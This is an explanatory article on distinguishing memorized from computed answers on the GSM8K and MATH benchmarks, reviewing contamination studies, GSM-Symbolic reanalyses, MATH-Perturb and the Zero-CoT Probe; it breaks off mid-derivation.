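# Telling recalled answers from computed answers on public math benchmarks

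## What recalling and computing an answer would each look like

Developers test large language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Anyone can usually download these benchmarks, and training data come largely from the web, so a model may have seen a published math problem and its answer during training. If the model answers that problem correctly, it may have computed the answer from the numbers in the question, or it may have recalled the answer from training. Researchers call the presence of benchmark items in training data contamination, whether the items appear word for word or reworded.

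Research on this question often uses two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems (7,500 for training, 1,000 for testing). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a worked solution. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 high-school competition problems (7,500 for training, 5,000 for testing), each with a full solution and a boxed final answer. The best model tested in that paper got 6.9% right. A year later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported 50.3% on MATH for Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical web pages and scientific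 papers, when its final answer was chosen by a vote among many sampled solutions.

### How public items reach training data

Some of the exposure is deliberate. Both benchmarks have a training split meant for developers to use, and *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the technical reports for the math models Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math confirm its use. Test questions can also end up in training data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI study that needed human labels on many solutions, moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into its training set and kept a random 500 for evaluation. Those 500 are now a separate benchmark, MATH-500.

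Other test items enter the training data by accident. Many of the competition problems in MATH are also on a public forum, Art of Problem Solving. *Llemma* (2023), which introduced an open math model of the same name, reports a search of the model's training corpus for any run of 30 consecutive tokens shared with a test item. About 7% of MATH test questions had a match, compared with 0.6% of the official solutions. For GSM8K, only two questions matched. In 49 of 100 MATH matches checked by hand, the web page gave a different solution that ended in the same answer. Such a page is enough to teach a model the link from question to answer, but a search for the official solution would miss it.

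Reworded copies are harder still to find. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on a family of open models, describes MATH-500 problems found in Chinese translation in candidate training data. In some, the required answer was a quantity derived from the original one, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Nvidia removed them before training. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists solution fragments, discussion records and synthetic data as other indirect ways for benchmark material to enter training data. For most models, then, an outsider has no good way to rule out that a given public item was in the training data.

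### One problem, two explanations

In a GSM8K problem that Lan and colleagues use as an illustration, Jack has a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the task is to find the average number of pages per book. The stack has 12 × 80 = 960 pages, so the average is 960 / 6 = 160. The 960 is an intermediate value, meaning that it is needed for the solution but does not appear in the question.

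Suppose a model outputs 160, which could be either a recalled or a computed answer. It is a *recalled answer* if the model produced it because training stored a link from this question to this answer. It is a *computed answer* if the model produced it by operating on the 12, the 80 and the 6, in a way that would still give the correct answer if those numbers changed. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that accuracy on final answers gives little insight into the process behind any one of them. For example, Lewkowycz and colleagues read Minerva's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers rested on incomplete or wrong reasoning, and about 30% at the hardest level.

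The ambiguity is worst for *direct answers*, which a model gives without writing any steps first. If a model first writes out that 12 × 80 = 960, that line becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest, and only an easy division remains. A model that has memorized 160 can therefore still compute it in writing, and can do the same with numbers it has never seen. This is why written steps hide memorization, as Lan and colleagues found. Without written steps, the model has to get from question to answer within its fixed stack of layers. Nwadike and colleagues argue that one pass through such a stack can carry out a fixed sequence of operations, but has difficulty with a search whose length depends on what it finds along the way. Jack's problem needs only two operations on small numbers, so a model that answers 160 directly could well have computed it.

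The arithmetic in GSM8K was not easy for early models. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to answer without writing out the working, and its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse on MATH when they wrote a solution before answering. Those models had low accuracy, though, so most of the written solutions were wrong.

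The obvious way to separate the two explanations is to change the question. A *paraphrase* changes the words but keeps the numbers and the answer. In Lan and colleagues' version, Maria has a pile of tomes, and the answer is still 160. A *number-changed variant* keeps the structure but changes the numbers, and therefore the answer. In theirs, Emily has 5 notebooks in a stack 15 inches high, at 90 pages to the inch, so the total is 1350 pages and each notebook has 270. Their variant also changes the wording, so the new wording could also explain a model's failure on it. A researcher with access to the model's internals can also search them for the intermediate total, 960. Here is what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

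| Test | Pure recall | Pure computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original (12, 80, 6) | 160 | 160 |
| Paraphrase, same numbers | 160 if the stored link is to the meaning; failure if it is to the exact wording | 160 |
| Number-changed variant (15, 90, 5) | Wrong, perhaps the old 160 | 270 |
| Search for 960 inside the model, on the original | Absent, unless the model also stored the worked solution | Present, if the model multiplies first |

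The paraphrase row is hedged because the evidence conflicts. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained models on corpora containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, and found that rephrasing the problems removed the gain from contamination as thoroughly as changing the numbers did. Lan and colleagues, who studied already trained math models, found that recall largely survives a paraphrase. Memorizing a problem's text may be different from memorizing which answer goes with which question, and training probably determines which of these a model does. In either case, failure on a paraphrase is evidence against computation, while success is consistent with both recall and computation.

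The caveat about the worked solution matters just as much, because GSM8K's solutions write out their arithmetic. In the public copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, the first problem's solution includes the calculation 48/2=24 between double angle brackets, and nearly every other solution has the same kind of annotation. A model that memorized Jack's problem along with a solution in this format could therefore have stored 960 as well as 160. Finding 960 inside the model would be weaker evidence of computation than it seems.

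Lewkowycz and colleagues ran an early version of the behavioural test in 2022. They took twenty MATH problems that Minerva had answered correctly and altered each by hand, changing either the wording or the numbers. Accuracy was not clearly higher on the originals, which they took as a sign of minimal memorization. But twenty problems is a small sample, and Minerva wrote out its steps, so it could have recomputed answers that it had also stored.

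### Between recall and computation

A model may not fit neatly into one column of the table. Training may have stored the method rather than the answer. For Emily's notebooks, the method is to multiply thickness by pages per inch, then divide by the number of books. A model that applies this *recalled method* gets 270. By the definition above, that is a computed answer because it depends on the numbers in the problem, even though the model never had to work out what to do. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen 3 problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. They suggest that the second may need little more than "muscle memory" to solve the next problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which training on reworded benchmark items also raises scores on other items from the same benchmark, but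 not on related benchmarks. Changing the numbers doesn't prevent either effect, since the familiar method still works.

Recalling smaller pieces of a solution is less of a concern. Minerva's solutions used memorized square roots and trigonometric identities, and Lewkowycz and colleagues think a strong model should combine such facts with real problem-solving.

A *shortcut* reaches the answer without the expected intermediate value. One valid shortcut for Jack's problem is to divide first, so that each book is 12 / 6 = 2 inches thick, and then multiply by 80. The same method gives 270 for Emily (3 inches at 90 pages per inch). A search for 960 or 1350 would find nothing, although the model computed both answers. An invalid shortcut can also give the right answer by coincidence. Doubling the pages per inch gives 160 for Jack, which is correct, but 180 for Emily, which is wrong. A model that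 used this shortcut would pass on the original and fail on the variant, as if it had memorized the item, even though it had stored nothing about Jack's problem.

A model may also *recall and compute an answer at the same time*. On the original problem, both processes give 160, so the output doesn't show which one produced it, and either might have been enough alone. On the variant, recall gives 160 and computation gives 270, and the answer depends on which has more influence. This limits what the behavioural test can show about a single item. A model that answers 270 for Emily can evidently do the sum, but it may still have used a stored answer for Jack.

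### Tools for looking inside

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for that token, called a hidden state. The 8-billion-parameter version of Minerva has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. In models of this kind, a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. So on Jack's problem, no hidden state can contain a computed 960 until the model has processed the 80, or a computed 160 until it has processed the 6. A recalled 160 could in principle appear earlier, once the model has read enough of the wording to identify the problem.

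A **probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one value from a model's hidden states. For Jack's problem, the researcher would run the model on many stack-of-books questions with different numbers, save the hidden states, and fit the classifier to predict each stack's total pages, leaving out the original problem. If the probe then reads 960 from the model's state on the original, the total can be recovered from that state, but the model may not use it.

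After the last layer, a model converts its hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state from a middle layer, to see which token scores highest at that point. If the intermediate result, 960, scores highest halfway through and the answer, 160, does so only near the end, that looks like arithmetic in progress. If 160 is the first token to stand out, recall becomes more plausible, though a shortcut would look much the same. The lens also depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If every digit is a separate token, the lens cannot show 960 as a whole, only a 9 that could have some other source.

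**Activation patching** changes the model's hidden states, whereas probes and the logit lens only read them. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. The prompts need to line up token for token, so suppose the second keeps the original wording of Jack's problem but uses Emily's numbers, 15, 90 and 5. The researcher copies a state that holds 1350 into the original run, replacing the state that holds 960. If the model divides that total by the number of books, it should now output 1350 / 6 = 225, which answers neither question and is very hard to explain by recall. If it still outputs 160, it may have recalled the answer, or it may keep the total somewhere the researcher did not patch. The cleanest comparisons use a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in a single token. If only the 12 changes to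 15, any difference between the runs must come from that number.

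## GSM-Symbolic: what an accuracy drop shows when only the numbers change

Lewkowycz and colleagues altered twenty problems by hand. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test on thousands of questions, using a program to fill in the numbers. They drew 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template, which replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and adds conditions that keep the question sensible. In one original question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube holds 14 balls. The template for this question requires the four kinds of toy to add up to the total. A template for Jack's stack of books would also need the pages to divide evenly among the books. One variant of the toy question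 has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, which makes the answer 90.

Each template produced 50 variants, for 5,000 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten variants of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They tested 25 models, four from OpenAI and the rest open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every prompt began with eight solved problems and asked the model to work step by step, so the results below are all for answers with written steps.

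### The reported drops

Most models did worse on the variants. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% on the 100 originals to an average of 79.1%, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, and the older Phi-2 from 53.0% to 41.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored almost the same on both (95.0% and 94.9%), and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops.

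GSM-Symbolic also changed names and numbers separately. Scores stayed close to the originals when only the names changed, and fell more when only the numbers did. Recall would produce this pattern, but so would harder arithmetic, because changing the names doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Some of the published figures look wrong. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b each have the same variant score as their own instruction-tuned version (25.6% and 74.6%). Gemma-7b also has the largest drop in the study, 24.4 points, and Llama3-8b has the largest gain, 13.6 points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran both models and found that Gemma-7b went from 48.0% to 47.7%, while Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%. They attribute the differences between the two studies mainly to changed model versions. A copying error seems at least as likely, since every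 discrepancy above 15 points is in a row that repeats another model's variant score.

The largest drops in the paper come from a different test, which adds an irrelevant clause to each question. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Many models subtract the five. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on questions like this, and Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65 points. These drops are not evidence about recall, because a model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistake, either because the clause distracted it or because it interpreted the clause as a hint about what to count.

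### How much of a drop is noise

A score on 100 questions is a rough measurement. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its score has a standard deviation of 5 points, and at 88% the standard deviation is about 3 points. The average over 5,000 variants varies less, but the score on the originals is still just as imprecise.

Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 variant scores with the original score using a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact. By that test, nearly every drop is significant. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) reanalyzed the results with Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance on both sides of the comparison. It found that only three of the 25 models were significantly worse on the variants, and one was significantly better. Two of those four, Gemma-7b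 and Llama3-8b, have doubtful figures. The other two are Phi-2 and an early Mistral model.

The same re-analysis also tested for a common trend across models. Versions of one model are not independent evidence, so it used one model from each of seven families. The drop was just significant with the largest model from each family (p = 0.047) but not with the smallest (p = 0.078).

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question doesn't have a fixed percentage chance of solving it, and that if they can solve it once, they should solve it every time, whatever names it uses. This is a fair criticism of reliability, but it has less to do with recall, because a model with no stored answers can still be erratic.

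### A test that respects the templates

The ICLR re-analysis was limited to overall scores. Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the open models and kept the result for every question, which allowed a better test.

A model's answers to an original question and its 50 variants tend to be right or wrong together. Gemma-2-27b-it, for example, got all 51 right or all 51 wrong on 56 of the 100 templates. On such templates, 50 variants give hardly more information than one. An analysis that treats all 5,000 answers to the variants as independent will therefore overstate the certainty of its results.

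Długosz and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model to each language model's answers. In the usual notation it is Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id), which stands for

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and Variant is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term u differs by template and accounts for how easy each template is for the model, so b measures the effect of being a variant. Researchers usually report this effect as an odds ratio, e to the power b, where 1 means no effect. For Phi-2 the odds ratio was 0.23. If Phi-2 has an 80% chance of answering an original correctly (odds of 4 to 1), its chance on the variants of that question is 48% (odds of 0.92 to 1).

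The researchers refitted the model on 2,000 resamples to see how much each estimate depended on the particular templates. They built each resample by drawing whole templates rather than single questions. The p-value is twice the share of the resampled estimates that fall on whichever side of zero has fewer of them.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy, all of them drops. But 20 tests at the 5% level should give about one false positive by chance, and after a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's drop was still significant.

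Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. The models answered the same questions, and many are closely related, so their results are not independent. Still, the agreement suggests that the variants were harder for these models on average. Stored answers to the original questions could explain this, but so could harder numbers in the variants.

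### The variants had bigger numbers

GSM-Symbolic was supposed to keep its numbers close to those in GSM8K. Długosz and colleagues extracted every whole number written in digits from both sets of questions and compared the two sets of numbers with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The numbers in GSM-Symbolic tended to be larger. The gap was 0.12 (p < 0.001), meaning that the share of numbers below some cutoff was 12 percentage points higher in GSM8K than in GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues had looked at the size of the answers. They noticed more three-digit answers in GSM-Symbolic but thought the models could handle them.

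The toy question shows how the shift happened. The ICLR Blogposts re-analysis points out that the question's template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200. The original values were 62 and 14, so the template cannot produce the original question.

To control for this, Długosz and colleagues defined a question's digit load as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. Each additional digit adds about 1. Jack's problem has the numbers 12, 80 and 6, for a load of 1.08 + 1.90 + 0.78 = 3.76. Emily's has 15, 90 and 5, for a load of 1.18 + 1.95 + 0.70 = 3.83. Emily's problem is a fair variant by this measure because the two loads are nearly equal. The toy question's variant with 238 toys is not, because its load is 7.38, compared with 5.14 for the original.

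With digit load added to the mixed model, each extra unit of load multiplies Phi-2's odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.76. Going from Jack's numbers to Emily's would lower the odds by about 2%, and going from the original toy question to the variant would lower them by about 46%.

The table lists the eight models with a significant drop. The last two columns show the effect of being a variant after controlling for digit load.

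| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, load controlled | p, load controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | < 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
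| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |

Four of the eight effects remain significant after controlling for digit load, and again only Phi-2's does after correction for multiple tests. Długosz and colleagues conclude that number size accounts for the other four. That explanation fits Phi-3.5-mini well, since its odds ratio moves from 0.33 to 0.59. It fits Gemma-2b less well, because the odds ratio moves only from 0.42 to 0.49, even though the p-value rises above 0.05. Digit load is also a crude measure of arithmetic difficulty. It leaves out carrying, fractions and the way a model splits numbers into tokens, so some arithmetic difficulty probably remains in the "controlled" column.

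Mirzadeh and colleagues discounted arithmetic errors as an explanation for the drop because they found that the equations Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions were almost as accurate on GSM-Symbolic (98.3% correct) as on GSM8K (98.9%). But small differences in accuracy compound over several equations. If a problem takes four equations and any error ruins the answer, the model would get all four right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. That 2.3-point gap is most of the 3.4-point drop that Długosz and colleagues measured for the model.

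### Rewriting the worked examples

If stored answers caused the drops, the drops should not depend much on how the eight worked examples at the top of the prompt are written. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions in those examples in four ways and left the test questions unchanged. One version only reworded the solutions, and another added headings for the given quantities, the quantity to find and the solution. The other two used short Python functions, so the model wrote code and a Python interpreter did the arithmetic.

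For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four new prompts. Phi-2's drop was the only one that had survived every statistical control. It remained under both ordinary-language prompts but disappeared under both code prompts, when the model no longer had to do its own arithmetic. With the simpler code prompt, Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Its score had risen by 27 points on the variants and slightly on the originals. If Phi-2 had been recalling answers, we would have expected its score on the originals to fall. It had also left many questions blank under the standard prompt, which has nothing to do with memory either.

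Recall is a more plausible explanation for the drops in Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral. Larger numbers did not explain these drops, and Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. Even for these two models, the evidence is mixed. With the headings in the prompt, Gemma-2-9b's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 71.2% on the variants and from 69.0% to 72.0% on the originals, so it could evidently solve many of the variants it had failed before. Mathstral's accuracy fell to 78.0% on the originals and rose to 77.7% on the variants, which is more compatible with some memorization.

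Changing the prompt can also lower accuracy by itself. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original questions dropped to 21% with the reworded examples and 16% with the headings, largely because it gave empty answers. When accuracy is that low, we can conclude very little from the lack of a significant gap. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate reliance on familiar wording from general sensitivity to format.

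### Better controls for difficulty

One way to control for number size is to fix the number of digits. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a tool called GSM-Ranges. They chose 100 GSM8K questions with one- and two-digit numbers and no division, and replaced the numbers at six levels. Level 1 keeps the number of digits, for example by changing 12, 80 and 6 to 15, 90 and 5. Level 6 uses numbers between one and ten million. Nine models each answered 5,000 questions per level and showed their working.

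Shrestha and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into Python, then ran the code. If the result was now correct, the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. If it was still wrong, they counted a logical error. In a hand check of 200 cases, 197 were classified correctly.

At level 1, Gemma 2 2B's logical error rate was 6 points higher on the changed questions than on the originals, and Mistral 7B v0.1's was 4 points higher. The gap was about 1 point for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini did 2 points better on the changed questions. Shrestha and colleagues read this as a possible sign of contamination in some models. It is clearer evidence than the GSM-Symbolic drops because the changed numbers are no larger than the original ones. But this test also has only 100 original questions, so a 4-point gap is four questions.

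Moving from level 1 to level 6 had a bigger effect. Logical errors rose by 14 points for Gemma 2 2B and by 10 for WizardMath 7B, but hardly at all for GPT-4o. Every level required the same steps, so large numbers can lead a model to set a problem up wrongly as well as to miscalculate. Excluding arithmetic errors therefore does not remove the whole effect of number size.

GSM1k consists of new problems written without templates to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that these problems are not public, which makes contamination much less likely. But no GSM1k problem corresponds to a particular GSM8K problem such as Jack's, so the two sets can be compared only as wholes. A gap in accuracy between them therefore cannot show which answers a model had stored. The gap also depends on how well the writers matched the difficulty.

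*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) checks the difficulty from within the benchmark. It uses 279 of the hardest MATH problems, 164 from the training split and 115 from the test split. Twelve annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version, which usually changes the numbers, can be solved by the original method. The hard version looks almost the same, but the original method no longer solves it. Eighteen models answered all three versions, writing out their steps.

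In the simple version, accuracy should fall on both splits if the new numbers are harder. If models can no longer use stored answers, it should fall mainly on the training split, which developers are free to train on. Here are the results for four of the models.

| Model | Training split, original | Training split, simple change | Test split, original | Test split, simple change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
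| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2% | 44.5% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| Mathstral-7B | 43.3% | 42.1% | 27.0% | 27.8% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath-13B solved 53 of the 164 training problems but only 12 of the changed versions, while its score on the test split rose slightly. Harder numbers or a general weakness at math would not produce this pattern. It is about the strongest behavioural evidence of recall found so far on these benchmarks, and it appeared even though the model could write out its steps.

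Mathstral's results were different. Its accuracy barely fell when the numbers changed, but it was much higher on training problems than on test problems, both before and after the change. The training problems don't seem to be inherently easier, since o1-mini has no such advantage on them. Mathstral probably learned the methods for those problems, which comparing only the originals with number-changed variants would not have revealed.

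The hard versions are meant to catch models that reuse a recalled method. Every model lost accuracy on them, and o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5%. Part of the drop is expected because the new problems need more advanced mathematics, so Huang and colleagues also read the incorrect solutions. In one original problem, three of ten people around a table will give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats (1/12). The hard version gives the presenters an order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third (1/36). Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one, followed the old reasoning and arrived at 1/12.

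Huang and colleagues estimated that this kind of memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, based on samples of 20 errors where the model had solved an easier version of the problem. The samples are small, and the labels depend on judgement. The 1/12 is still a useful warning, because it is the answer to the original problem and would look recalled if we couldn't see the working. The model had actually computed it again, using a method that no longer applied.

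### What written steps leave visible

A memorized answer raises a model's score only on a question the model would otherwise have got wrong. The measured drop is therefore roughly the share of questions the model got right only through memorization, plus any accuracy lost because the variants are harder, plus or minus noise. In GSM-Symbolic, the added difficulty and the noise are large enough to account for much of the drop that was attributed to memorization.

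Results on individual templates are slightly more informative. On 9 of the 100 templates, Phi-2's accuracy on the original and on the variants differed by more than 80 points. If a model solves an original but fails nearly all of its 50 variants, it is reasonable to check whether it stored the original's answer. But the model answered each original only once, so a correct answer may have been luck, and a badly chosen range of numbers can make all 50 variants harder than the original.

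The absence of a drop is even weaker evidence. A model that had memorized the answers to all 100 originals, and could solve 95% of such questions by writing out the steps, would score 100% on the originals and 95% on equally hard variants. That 5-point drop would be easy to mistake for noise. GPT-4o's scores of 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants show that it could solve nearly all the variants, but it may have memorized any number of the originals.

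Now suppose the same model has to answer directly and can compute only 30% of the answers that way. It still scores 100% on the originals because it memorized their answers, but it scores 30% on the variants, a gap of 70 points. The percentages are invented, but the direction is realistic, since the early model that Cobbe and colleagues trained lost three quarters of its accuracy when it had to skip the written steps. A small drop with written steps therefore doesn't imply a small drop without them. Arithmetic also limits accuracy more when the model answers directly, so the numbers in the variants need to match those in the originals even more closely than they did in GSM-Symbolic.

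## Direct answers on original and number-changed problems: the Zero-CoT Probe

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), a study of where written steps (chain of thought, or CoT) improve accuracy, pointed out that memorized answers should narrow the gap between direct answers and answers with written steps. In May 2026, Lan and colleagues introduced the Zero-CoT Probe, a contamination test that compares a model's direct answers on a benchmark with its direct answers on number-changed variants. The test uses only the model's outputs, not a classifier that reads hidden states, as the word "probe" might suggest.

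### How the test works

In open-weight models, Lan and colleagues manipulated the tokens directly to cut out the working, so the model had to give its final answer straight after the question. This isn't possible with commercial models, so they prompted those to give only the answer.

Lan and colleagues call a model's ability to compute direct answers its "superpower", and they measure it with a reference set of problem variants. OpenAI's o3-mini writes each variant by changing the original problem's story and numbers while keeping its logical structure and the numbers' order of magnitude, then solves it. For example, a problem about Jack's stack of books becomes one about Emily's notebooks. Two other models check each result, and o3-mini tries again unless both accept it.

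The test has four scores. Accuracy is the share of direct answers that are correct. Consistency is the share that match the answer the same model gives after writing out its steps, so it needs no answer key. The other two scores use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. One is simply the probability of the first token of the correct answer. The other covers the whole answer, taking the geometric mean over its K tokens, with the correct earlier tokens already in place each time:

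P_all = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K)

Suppose a model splits the answer 160 into digits and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. The first-token score is 0.9, and the all-token score is the cube root of their product, 0.27, or about 0.65. These scores reflect partial knowledge that accuracy misses. But a model can also get the first digit right from a rough estimate of the answer's size.

### From a gap to a confidence score

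Each original has its own variant, so Lan and colleagues used paired tests. For accuracy and consistency, they used McNemar's test, which compares the number of problems the model got right only in the original with the number it got right only in the variant. If the model hasn't memorized the originals and the variants are equally hard, these numbers should differ only by chance. For the probability scores, they resampled the problems 10,000 times to test whether the gap could be due to chance. All the tests are one-sided, so only a higher score on the originals counts as evidence of memorization.

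They then converted the p-value into a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the benchmark is contaminated than if it is not. A p-value doesn't determine a Bayes factor, but it does limit how large one can be. For p below 1/e (about 0.37), the limit is

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

and for larger p it is 1. The confidence score is B / (B + 1). If p = 0.01, then ln p is −4.605, and e × 0.01 × 4.605 is about 0.125. That makes B about 8 and the score 8/9, or about 0.89.

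A score of 0.89 is the highest probability of contamination that a p-value of 0.01 can support, not an estimate of that probability. The formula comes from a 2015 paper on statistical practice, *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*. The paper warns that a small bound shows the evidence is weak, but a large one is harder to interpret because the true Bayes factor may be lower. It adds that the bound can fail slightly for one-sided tests. The score also assumes a prior probability of contamination of 50%. With a prior of 10%, the same p-value supports a probability of at most 0.47.

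The score cannot fall below 0.5. Even a model that did far better on the variants than on the originals would get 0.5, so that score means only that the test found no evidence of recalled answers.

The confidence score measures how sure we can be that an accuracy gap exists, and the size of the gap has to come from the accuracies themselves. Lan and colleagues say the score also quantifies how severe the contamination is, but their own data contradict this. When they tested a deliberately contaminated model on 50 problems, it got 28% of the originals and 18% of the variants right, for a confidence score of 0.578. With 100 problems, the percentages were the same but the confidence score was 0.794. With 1,000 problems, the gap was still 10 points and the confidence score was 1.000.

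### Training problems and clean problems

Lan and colleagues tested two math models with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They used problems from the training splits of GSM8K and MATH, which both developers had trained on. They drew 500 problems at random from GSM8K and 100 from each of the seven subjects in MATH. As a clean control, they used GSM1k, whose publication came after both models' training cutoffs. These are the accuracies for direct answers:

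| Model | Problems | Originals | Paraphrases | Reference set | Confidence score, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH, training | 37.1% | 30.0% | 20.7% | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K, training | 29.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% | 0.989 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1k | 16.0% | – | 21.5% | 0.500 |
| Qwen-Math | MATH, training | 53.1% | 47.1% | 35.3% | 1.000 |
| Qwen-Math | GSM8K, training | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% | 1.000 |
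| Qwen-Math | GSM1k | 23.5% | – | 22.0% | 0.500 |

As expected, the gaps appear on the problems that the models had trained on, and they are larger than most of the drops in GSM-Symbolic. The GSM1k control is weaker than its reported sample size suggests. Lan and colleagues list 500 GSM1k problems, but they report scores of 21.5% and 23.5%, which are impossible with 500 problems. All their GSM1k percentages would fit a sample of 200. With so few problems, DeepSeek-Math's 5.5-point gap in the unexpected direction could easily be chance, and chance could just as easily have hidden a small gap in the expected direction.

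The paraphrases help show how much of the gap comes from the new wording in the reference set. When they replaced the originals, 57% to 71% of the gap remained, depending on the model and benchmark. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the numbers and the answer. The rest may be recall that needs the exact wording, or the paraphrasing may have made some problems harder to follow.

Lan and colleagues also deliberately contaminated models. They split Omni-MATH, a set of 4,344 olympiad-level problems, into two halves and paraphrased every problem in one half six times. They trained Qwen2.5-Math on the paraphrases and their solutions, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given solutions. They then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several solutions to each problem and training favours those that end in the right answer.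 On the trained half, the model's direct accuracy was 26.1% on the original wording and 17.5% on the variants. On the other half, the figures were 13.8% and 12.3%. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B, which was trained on half of a collection of science, business and finance questions. It scored 24.8% on the originals and 15.4% on the variants in the trained half, and 15.3% and 14.4% in the other half.

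### Why the gap disappears with written steps

When Lan and colleagues let Qwen-Math write out its working on the same GSM8K training problems, its accuracy rose to 95.8% on the originals, 94.6% on the paraphrases and 96.2% on the reference set. The originals' 12-point lead over the reference set became a 0.4-point deficit, and the confidence score fell from 1.000 to 0.500, although the model and its training were the same.

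The model scores 96.2% on the variants, so memorized answers could raise its score on the original problems by at most 3.8 points. If it had memorized a fifth of the answers, we would expect a gain of less than one point. In the study by Huang and colleagues, MetaMath-13B could show a large drop with written steps only because it failed most of the changed problems.

### How many answers were recalled

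The accuracies allow an estimate of how much a model recalled, which the confidence score cannot give. Call the accuracy on the originals S, the accuracy on the reference set c, and the share of originals whose answers the model recalls m. Suppose that recall always gives the right answer, and that the model solves the remaining originals at the same rate as the variants. Then

S = m + (1 − m)c, so m = (S − c) / (1 − c)

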